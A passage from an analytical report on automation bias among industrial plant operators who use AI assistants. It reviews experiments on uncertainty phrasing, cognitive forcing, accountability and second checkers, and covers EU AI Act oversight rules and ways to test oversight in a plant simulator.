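Expressed uncertainty can also change what people accept. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that participants improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such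 as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The pilot by Sohn and colleagues is consistent with these findings, as an expression of doubt was associated with more checking of citations.

These participants were members of the public, and the benefit depends on the assistant expressing doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong. In the drum case the assistant states a wrong answer confidently, so that answer would be among the 20 errors with no sign of doubt. Operators who had learned to check only uncertain answers might be less likely to catch it than if the assistant never expressed uncertainty. Where operators already reject too much good advice, as the Siemens inspectors did when they saw only the AI's score, more expressions of doubt could also make their decisions worse.

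### Evidence before the advice

For someone who weighs everything correctly, the order of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose that a high-level alarm on the drum is four times as likely to come from a drifting transmitter as from a stuck valve, and ignore other causes. A diagnosis of drift is ten times as likely if the transmitter has in fact drifted. A rising second gauge with a low outlet flow is 500 times as likely if the valve has stuck. The odds of drift are then

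4 × 10 × 1/500 = 0.08,

or a probability of about 7%, whichever item the operator sees first. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the diagnosis and the readings are independent once the true fault is known.)

| Order | Probability of drift after the first item | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, then readings | 98% | 7% |
| Readings, then diagnosis | 1% | 7% |

Order therefore matters in practice only if people stop early or let the first item affect how they read the second, and both are plausible. An operator who sees the wrong diagnosis first and stops there is almost certain of the wrong fault. Some AutoCAMS participants opened every reading but did not take them in, and most of these participants later reported a value that would have fitted the wrong diagnosis. They would not have expected that value if they had seen the reading before any diagnosis.

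Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, but they did not test it. Kupfer and colleagues cite a related hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues. People who received an automated ranking before they could see the applicants' information were less satisfied with their decisions, and felt less capable, than people who saw the information first and received the ranking later. This doesn't show that the second group would have caught more errors, because people can be more satisfied with their decisions without being more accurate. It also doesn't isolate the effect of where the evidence appears on the screen, because the two groups received the ranking at different times.

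The benefit of putting sources first also depends on how the assistant chooses them. If it diagnoses transmitter drift and then searches for a supporting passage, moving that passage to the top only makes the operator think of drift sooner. The evidence shown first should depend on the alarm, not the diagnosis. For every high-level alarm on the drum, for example, the screen could show the second gauge, the inlet flow and the outlet flow before any explanation. Engineers could choose these readings in advance, so that an assistant that misdiagnosed the fault could not leave them out.

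Operators may still skip the evidence, as Frantz's participants skipped the separate warnings. Suppose 40% of operators look at the second gauge when it comes after the recommendation and 80% when it comes before, and 95% of those who look notice that it contradicts the recommendation. They would catch 38% of such errors when the gauge comes after and 76% when it comes before. But if a fixed block of readings at the top of every answer became so familiar that only half as many of those who looked noticed the contradiction, the second figure would also fall to 38%.

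### When a later correction works better

Telling people whether a claim is true can help more after they read it than before. Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed people news headlines and labelled each one true or false before, during or after they read it. A week later, those who saw the labels afterwards were best at telling true headlines from false ones.

The task differs from an operator's in three ways. The researchers told participants whether each headline was true, whereas an operator has to work that out from a manual passage or a gauge reading. The study measured what participants believed a week later, but an operator's drum may overflow within minutes. Participants also did nothing between reading a headline and learning whether it was true, so a late correction did no harm, while an operator may have bypassed the alarm by then.

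The result is more relevant to training. If people learn more from a correction after they have formed a belief, reviewing the assistant's past mistakes with operators might work better than listing its weaknesses in advance. The AutoCAMS results fit this idea, since participants who had experienced a wrong diagnosis later made fewer errors than those who had only received a warning.

### A possible order for the drum alarm

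The studies suggest a layout for the drum alarm that a plant could try, though nobody has shown that it reduces errors.

1. The second gauge, the inlet flow and the outlet flow appear first, with their trends over the last ten minutes.
2. The assistant's diagnosis follows, with any uncertainty it has about this particular fault.
3. The site's condition for a bypass is part of the instruction: "If the second gauge is steady, bypass the alarm."
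4. The link to the manual's section on recalibration comes beside the step that uses it.

The hazard warning belongs immediately before the bypass rather than at the top, because an operator who is about to act would read it there. There is also no general disclaimer at the top, because it would be the same for every alarm.

This order slows operators down even when the diagnosis is right, which is most of the time. If the extra readings took 10 seconds at each of 1,000 alarms, operators would spend nearly three hours on them. That seems minor compared with an overflow, but the delay would matter most during a flood of alarms, when the formaldehyde participants already had trouble following good advice. A plant might therefore reserve the layout for recommendations that would be dangerous if wrong, which would also keep it less familiar and harder to ignore.

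## Ways to keep the operator's own judgement in the decision

An operator can accept a recommendation without thinking about it, whatever order the information comes in. A plant can also require operators to commit to a diagnosis before they see the recommendation, withhold the recommendation, ask operators to explain their decisions, or add a second person. In experiments, some of these measures reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, but none eliminated it, and some also led people to follow good advice less often. No experiment seems to have tested any of them with industrial workers using a language model.

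| Measure | What the operator does differently | Cause of error it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Waits, asks for the advice or answers first | Accepting advice without forming a view |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Compares the possible faults and chooses one | Incomplete checking, discounting contrary readings |
| Accountability | Explains the decision to someone later | Incomplete checking |
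| Second checker | Has a colleague diagnose the fault separately | Errors that one person misses |

### Steps that make people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to add. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested removing another.

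Some participants saw the advice and its reasons immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer before seeing them and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows the results for deciding which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
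| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also cost people some good advice. With a quarter of the advice wrong, the averages imply the following accuracy on questions where the advice was right:

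- advice shown at once: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or about 72%
- cognitive forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or about 67%

This 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and chance could account for some or all of it.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, though not more difficult. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A plant that let operators choose their favourite interface might therefore get the one that does least to stop them following wrong recommendations.

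Later studies with language models have not clearly replicated the benefit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants identified the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

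Overreliance was lowest in the group that identified assumptions and highest in the what-if group. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's claim that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore overstates the results. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than the control group's. Participants considered the what-if exercise more helpful, although overreliance was highest in that group.

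*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study in which forcing steps failed. Three such steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The steps did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues also found a larger benefit among people who do. A compulsory step in a plant might likewise most help operators who would have been careful anyway.

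### A diagnosis on record before the advice

An operator who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In the earlier example, the aid diagnosed 950 of 1,000 alarms correctly, and the operator alone would have diagnosed 850 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the alarms divide as follows.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 808 | 42 |
| Operator wrong | 142 | 8 |

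Apart from the 8 cases in which both are wrong, the operator and the aid disagree 184 times. The aid is wrong in 42 of these, or 23%, compared with 5% of all cases. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check another reading, but not to overrule the aid, which is still right more than three-quarters of the time. By checking a reading that settles each disagreement, the operator could catch as many as 42 of the aid's 50 errors.

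People often abandon a right answer when an AI recommends a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time, with a plausible range of 22% to 49%. This share is the stricter measure of automation bias.

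Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 participants answer before they saw a language model's advice. In one task, which used difficult reasoning questions from a law-school entrance test, participants given ordinary advice still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when their first answer differed from it. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many of these participants were already wrong and had little to lose by switching. Participants' confidence also rose more after a bad decision about whether to follow the advice than after a good one, so asking operators how sure they are would not reliably expose their mistakes.

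Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's helps less when the person and the AI find the same cases difficult. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists used an AI in 5,264 readings, and its diagnosis was wrong in 120. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of those, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

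The unaided diagnosis could have been right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, about a third, compared with 85% in the invented example. Pathologists switched to the AI's error in 12 of those 39 cases (31%), close to the physicians' rate. Without the unaided diagnoses, all 93 matches would have looked like trust in the AI.

The operator's choices should include "unsure". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to give an answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. If operators can choose "unsure" only after seeing the AI's diagnosis, they will probably hardly ever choose it.

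Recording a diagnosis could also make an operator defend it, though an essay-writing experiment offers some reassurance. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents about a local decision and asked them to argue for a choice. Among those with 30 minutes, participants who had a chatbot for only the last 10 minutes wrote less one-sided essays than those who had no chatbot, with about as many arguments. The participants with late access seem to have stayed open to other views after working alone.

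Having operators make their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation may make little difference to average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which an AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. However, average accuracy doesn't show how people respond to wrong advice.

### Evidence without a recommendation

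Evaluative AI shows a person evidence for and against the options they are considering and leaves the choice to them. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills credit the idea to Miller, who contrasted it with systems that recommend one option and then justify it. In the drum case, the screen might look like this.

| Evidence | The transmitter has drifted | The outlet valve has stuck |
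|---|---|---|
| The transmitter reads high | For | For |
| The second gauge is rising | Against | For |
| The outlet flow has dropped to a third | Against | For |
| The manual says this type of transmitter can drift | Shows only that drift is possible | No bearing |

This makes it harder to skip or dismiss the contrary readings, and it shows how little the citation contributes. It would help less with a third cause of error, which is looking at a reading without taking it in.

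There is little experimental evidence. De Vries and colleagues asked 21 doctors and medical students to assess forearm fractures in children using two simulated systems. The first recommended a diagnosis and treatment, while the second let them test and compare several possibilities. Every third case contained a wrong output. The researchers found no significant differences between doctors and students in how the change of system affected them. Students seemed to cope worse with wrong outputs when they had to test the possibilities themselves, but with so few people this could easily be chance. If the pattern were real, new operators might need more guidance than the second system gives.

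A milder design shows the AI's reasoning but not its answer. Bo and colleagues tested this on the reasoning questions and on a task of estimating the number of beans in a jar.

| | Ordinary advice | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: switched to wrong advice | 56% | 37% |
| Reasoning: switched to right advice | 66% | 58% (not significant) |
| Estimates: moved towards bad advice | 85% | 57% |
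| Estimates: moved towards good advice | 91% | 67% |

In the estimation task, people had to finish the calculation themselves to learn what the AI was suggesting. This reduced their use of good advice almost as much as their use of bad advice, and nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on their first answer. A one-line reminder to verify the advice worked better on the reasoning questions, reducing switching to wrong advice to 44% without reducing the use of correct advice. However, each person saw only four pieces of advice, too few for the reminder to become familiar.

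An aid can also report the state of the plant without suggesting a cause or an action. On the drum, it might show that the level is rising by a metre every six minutes and predict when the drum will overflow. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, an inaccurate aid of this kind did less harm than one that recommended an action, though the AutoCAMS experiments found no clear difference. Withholding advice also has a drawback when the advice is good, since AutoCAMS participants diagnosed routine faults less accurately without an aid.

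### Accountability for the decision

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied students in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Accountability could work by giving people a reason to complete their checks. It can help someone who opens the right reading but misreads it only if it also makes them look more carefully.

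This result seems to conflict with the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which a responsibility notice had no significant effect. The experiments used different tasks and held participants accountable in different ways, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Reminding operators that they are legally responsible is a weaker measure than having a supervisor regularly ask them how they reached a decision.

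Higher stakes alone may not change much. In the experiment on "I don't know" answers, offering money raised the share of people who withheld judgement when they saw AI advice from 1% to 7%. Among people offered money but given no advice, 39% withheld judgement.

Accountability can also increase overreliance. If a plant investigates only when operators reject the assistant's advice, accepting it becomes the safer choice. The warehouse workers who follow bad instructions to protect their performance figures face the same incentive. A supervisor could instead review a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations and ask which readings the operator used for each. Judging operators by what they could have known, rather than by how the decision turned out, would also give them less reason to reject good advice out of fear.

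### A second person's check

Two people catch more errors than one only if the second person notices what the first has missed. The probability that a wrong recommendation gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

Suppose each person alone would miss 40% of wrong diagnoses. The table shows what happens under three invented conditions.

| Situation | First misses | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
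|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| The second person sees the AI's diagnosis and the first person's approval | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| As above, and the first person checks less because a colleague will check too | 50% | 80% | 40% |

In the last row, the second person adds work and no protection.

*Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had failed to report and to follow wrong directions that other instruments contradicted. A second signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the advice independently.

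A plant could make the check more independent by showing the second operator the alarm and the readings but hiding the AI's diagnosis and the first operator's decision. Nobody seems to have tested this with industrial AI. The pathologists' results suggest that it may not catch every error, because people can make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. A second operator who knows that transmitters often drift might make the same wrong guess as the first. A small plant may also have only one qualified operator on a night shift, leaving nobody to do the second check.

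### A sequence for the faulty drum diagnosis

The separator drum case shows how several of these measures could work together. Suppose the operator, like the assistant, first suspects transmitter drift.

1. **Record a diagnosis.** The high-level alarm sounds, and the assistant's answer stays hidden. The operator chooses between "the transmitter reads too high", "the level is really rising", "something else" and "unsure", and picks the transmitter.
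2. **Open the reading that separates the two faults.** The screen asks for the second gauge, which engineers chose in advance. The operator watches the gauge for 30 seconds, during which the level rises about 8 centimetres, and enters "rising".
3. **See the advice with the quoted passage.** The assistant recommends bypassing the alarm and quotes the manual on transmitter drift. Beside the quotation, the screen shows the operator's entry and the reading that drift would produce: "rising" and "steady".
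4. **Confirm or reject it with a reason.** The operator rejects the advice, giving the rising gauge and the low outlet flow as reasons. The alarm stays active, and the operator cuts the feed and sends a technician to the valve.

The first step does not prevent the error here, because the operator and the assistant agree on the wrong fault. The reading on the second gauge reveals the error. If the system had required a check only when the two diagnoses differed, the error would have gone undetected.

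| Step | Cause of error | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record a diagnosis | Accepting advice without forming a view | Some experimental support, though people often give up a right answer |
| Open the decisive reading | Incomplete checking | Inference from AutoCAMS, where some people skipped such readings |
| Enter what it shows | Looking without taking in | Inference |
| See the quoted passage | Trusting a source that does not support the claim | Experimental support for checking documents, none for diagnosing live faults |
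| Give a reason | Discounting contrary evidence | Inference, with mixed evidence on accountability |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. It also depends on a working second gauge and on engineers having thought of the right pair of faults. Practice with wrong diagnoses, which helped AutoCAMS participants, might prepare operators for the cases the list leaves out.

### Where extra steps do harm

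In an emergency, the extra steps can take longer than the operator has. The drum's level rises by about 17 centimetres a minute. With a metre left before it overflows, the operator has six minutes, and a 90-second sequence of steps takes a quarter of that. With only 20 centimetres left, the drum overflows after 72 seconds, before the operator has finished the steps. In that case, the operator should cut the feed before diagnosing the fault, and the interface must never block that action.

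The essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues illustrates the danger of working alone first when time is short. The table lists the average essay scores.

| When the chatbot was available | 10 minutes in total | 30 minutes in total |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes to write an essay, those who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than those who had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, those who had it only at the end scored higher, but not significantly. The evidence against late help under time pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence for it when there is plenty of time. The researchers planted no wrong advice, and writing an essay is very different from handling an alarm.

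For recommendations that leave enough time, extending the earlier cost-benefit model shows when a forced step is worthwhile. Its average net gain is

q × g × L − (1 − q) × r × M − c,

where q, L and c are the chance of an error, the loss avoided and the cost in time, as before. The step helps people catch an extra share g of wrong advice, but it also leads them to reject an extra share r of right advice, at a loss of M each time.

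Suppose 5% of the advice is wrong and the step takes one minute. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests rough values of 20% for g and 5% for r. The losses in the table are invented and given in minutes of lost production.

| Recommendation | Loss if wrong and accepted | Loss if right and rejected | Average benefit of the step | Average cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a sensor and restart the line | 60 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
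| Bypass a high-level alarm | 10,000 | 60 | 100 | 3.9 |
| Shut down an overheating unit | 600 | 10,000 | 6 | 476 |

The step is well worth adding before an alarm bypass but slightly wasteful before a routine restart. Before an emergency shutdown it does great harm, because operators reject correct advice a few more times, and that does far more harm than an unnecessary shutdown. Hazard alone is therefore a poor guide to how much friction to add. Actions that remove a protection, such as bypassing an alarm, need more friction than actions that make the plant safer.

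Frequent use also makes the sequence time-consuming. If it takes one minute, an operator who consults the assistant 4,000 times a year would spend about 67 hours on it. If the plant required it only for the 2% of recommendations that weaken a protection, the operator would spend 80 minutes a year on it and be less likely to do it by habit.

A confirmation box is especially easy to tick by habit. One click on "I have checked the second gauge" makes an acceptance look verified in the record, whether or not the operator has looked. Entering the gauge's value is harder to do without looking, though an operator could still guess or copy an old number. A required reason can also turn into a stock phrase. The experiments were too short to show how quickly these habits form. Sessions lasted about 10 minutes in the study by Bo and colleagues, 15 in the one by Buçinca and colleagues, and an hour in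 the one by Ghosh and colleagues.

A plant could match the steps to the action as follows, though this scheme is inferred from the evidence and untested.

| Recommended action | Steps before the operator can act |
|---|---|
| Makes the plant safer, such as cutting the feed | None, with a review afterwards |
| Routine and easy to reverse | None, with the relevant readings on the screen |
| Costly if wrong, with time to think | Record a diagnosis and open the decisive reading |
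| Removes a protection, such as bypassing an alarm | The full sequence, plus a second person's separate diagnosis if time allows |

Engineers should assign actions to these levels in advance. If the assistant chose the level itself, it could mistake a filling drum for a drifting transmitter and then classify the bypass as routine.

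## Rules on human oversight, and how to test whether it works

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk and mentions automation bias by name. The oversight duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and many industrial assistants may fall outside them. Neither the Act nor the official guidance described below limits how much wrong advice operators may accept, so a plant has to measure for itself whether its oversight works.

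### Article 14 of the AI Act

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, addresses providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. They must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias)
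- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 stresses awareness of automation bias for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 requires no such check for other uses, including bypassing a plant's alarm.

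Article 26 separately requires employers who use a high-risk system ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that employers should have to make workers aware of it, to the extent that employers control its causes. This is an interpretation, as the Act does not state such a duty.

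Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty doesn't match the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but an employer decides how many alarms one operator handles on a night shift. They also see a considerable risk that providers will only tell users that automation bias exists. The AutoCAMS and hiring experiments support this concern, because participants still made errors after a warning.

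One defence of the weak wording is that researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias and what reduces it, and a fixed list of measures for every AI system would miss differences between workplaces. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research. They also argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider should have to find out whether its measures work.

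The Act names overreliance but not underreliance, so providers also have a reason to design systems that make people too quick to reject advice. The employer would then have to deal with the extra errors. At the Siemens factory, workers who saw only the AI's score already rejected too much good advice, so more suspicion could have made the results worse.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk

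An industrial AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six infrastructure uses: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

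The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

| AI system | Basis | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that monitors workers' performance or assigns tasks according to their behaviour | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
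| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section B | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Tool for convenience or optimisation whose failure would endanger nobody | Not high-risk | – |

The second row could cover some of the software that directs warehouse workers.

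The Digital Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or quality control do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

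The drum assistant is hard to classify under these rules. Its vendor could describe it as user assistance, but a wrong diagnosis could lead an operator to bypass an alarm and overfill the drum. Even if that makes it a safety component, it would also need to be part of a regulated product or fall under a listed use. Chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure. The drum may count as pressure equipment, but a separate program that answers operators' questions is not obviously a component of it.

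The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may help classify infrastructure systems, but they are not binding and came out in May, before the final amendments. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to be high-risk, and purely informative functions do not count. A vendor could use that exclusion for an assistant that only answers questions, but a system that makes a specific recommendation could not claim the separate exemption for preparatory tasks.

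Older systems may remain outside the rules for years. If a provider puts a model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design, and later units of the same unchanged model are exempt too. A plant could therefore buy an assistant in 2029 that does not have to meet Article 14. Vendors often update language models, which will raise the question of when an update counts as a significant change.

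Employers that use any AI system at work must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### The Machinery Regulation

According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, a robot or packing machine with an AI safety component comes under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would originally have applied to such machines directly, but the UK Government explains that the requirements will now appear in the Machinery Regulation.

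The European Commission must first write the rules, in delegated acts that must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the practical effect will depend on what the acts contain.

The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. Manufacturers may therefore have to design machines for human oversight without either regulation requiring factories to give the overseers training and authority. National workplace-safety law may impose some of the missing duties. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, expects employers to assess uses of AI that affect health and safety and to reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

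### Guidance for operational technology

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software, such as sensors, controllers and operators' displays, that control physical processes. The guidance is advice to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, not law.

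The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect companies to use them mostly in business networks, away from the controls, though they also describe AI recommendations that support operators' decisions.

An assistant that recommends bypassing an alarm formally complies with this advice, because the operator decides. In practice, the difference between advising and deciding depends on how often operators reject wrong recommendations. If they accept 80% of them, the model effectively makes the decision in those cases.

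CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses (an omission error) and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to respond if it is wrong. In the drum case, that would mean practising with the second gauge. Such training fits the evidence better than a general warning because operators learn where to look.

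They also want plants to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. Falling back to manual control only works if operators can still run the equipment themselves.

The guidance also calls for plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a fault, and a detector finds 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. Operators would see about ten false alarms for every real one and could reasonably come to expect the next alarm to be false.

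CISA and its partners say that human involvement improves detection of AI errors, but they do not report how many errors operators catch. Like Article 14, their guidance describes what oversight should achieve, and a plant cannot assume that its operators achieve it.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models publish aims for how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and not to encourage reliance that people would not endorse on reflection. Anthropic also describes a world in which people's trust in AI depends on whether the AI deserves it.

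The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask the model to express uncertainty when it could affect a user's decision. They rank a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. They also discourage needless disclaimers, which fits the concern that a warning under every answer carries no information.

These are aims, and neither document measures how well the models meet them. The drum assistant's confident mistake would go against both, but a model cannot flag a mistake it has no sign of. A vendor adds its own instructions, documents and interface, any of which could change how the model expresses doubt.

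Before any operator uses the assistant, engineers could give it the data from several hundred past alarms with known causes and count how often it expresses doubt when it is wrong and when it is right. They could also check whether its citations support its claims. The plant would still have to test how operators respond to the assistant.

### What an override rate leaves out

Many plants could easily report an override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. It depends on three things:

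override rate = q × (1 − O) + (1 − q) × U,

where q is the share of recommendations that are wrong, O is overreliance and U is underreliance. One number cannot reveal all three.

Suppose two plants each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and the operators at each plant override 30.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 2 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
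| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Overreliance | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| Underreliance | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Correct decisions | 996 | 942 |

Oversight works well at Plant A. At Plant B, operators reject correct and wrong advice at almost the same rate, as if choosing at random, and they make fewer correct decisions than the 970 the assistant would make alone. Both plants have the same assistant error rate and the same override rate, so these two rates would not distinguish them.

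If operators override recommendations more often than the assistant is wrong, they must be rejecting some correct advice. For example, if 0.5% of recommendations are wrong and operators override 3%, at least five out of six overrides reject correct advice. A minimum override rate would be a poor target for managers or regulators to set, because operators could meet it by rejecting harmless routine advice.

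### A test in the simulator

To measure overreliance directly, plant staff have to know which recommendations are wrong. They can safely ensure this by inserting wrong recommendations into a training simulator.

1. Engineers write scenarios from past alarms. Most contain correct advice, and a few contain a wrong diagnosis, a missed fault or an accurate citation to the wrong section of the manual. Each error must be detectable from information in the simulator.
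2. Operators work through them without knowing which advice is wrong. Chance decides whether they see the version with citations or the one without. Others handle the same faults with no assistant, which shows how hard the faults are.
3. The simulator records which readings and documents operators open, how long they spend on them, and what they decide.
4. After a wrong recommendation, an instructor asks what the decisive reading showed. As in AutoCAMS, this helps to separate skipped checks from readings that the operator opened but did not take in.

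The next table shows invented results for 30 operators who each complete two sessions with each version. Every session has 20 recommendations, one of which is wrong.

| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 18 of 60 (30%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 114 of 1,140 (10%) | 57 of 1,140 (5%) |
| All decisions correct | 89% | 93% |
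| Average time on checks | 40 s | 25 s |

With citations, operators make more correct decisions overall, but they check less and accept more of the wrong advice. A plant that measured only accuracy would conclude that citations had helped. But citations could have made the plant less safe if the wrong advice included dangerous alarm bypasses.

However, 60 wrong recommendations per version are too few to show whether citations affect overreliance. The true rate with citations could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to 27 points higher, even before accounting for the same operators appearing several times. To reliably detect a real increase from 30% to 40%, the plant would need about 350 wrong recommendations per version. At one error per session, that means about 350 sessions with each version.

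Few plants could run that many sessions. They could put more errors in each session, but operators would then become more suspicious than they are at work. Instead, several plants that use the same assistant could combine their results. A small test is still useful for finding a large failure, such as a wrong diagnosis that most operators accept.

Operators may also check more carefully in a simulator than on an ordinary shift, so a plant could compare check times in the simulator with those in its live logs. If operators take 40 seconds in the simulator and 5 seconds at work, the simulator result probably overstates how well oversight works.

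Such tests would also help to prove automation bias in court. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision can rarely prove it, and that repeating the situation as an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the records, including time stamps. A plant with simulator results from before an accident could show how operators usually responded to similar advice.

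### Whether operators can stop the action

Noticing an error does not help if the operator cannot act on it in time. Suppose the drum will overflow in six minutes. If the operator takes two minutes to recognise that the diagnosis is wrong, then needs another five to get a supervisor's approval to cut the feed, the drum will overflow.

The test should therefore continue until the simulated plant is safe, with the usual approval rules and a real supervisor on the phone. The stop function in Article 14 halts the AI system, not the industrial process. Switching off the assistant would not stop the drum from filling, so operators need to practise stopping both the assistant and the process.

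### Blame and the authority to refuse

A rule that an operator must approve every recommendation also makes the operator someone to blame. If operators have only seconds to decide, or if they lose a bonus when production stops, their approval offers little protection, but their names are still on record beside the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

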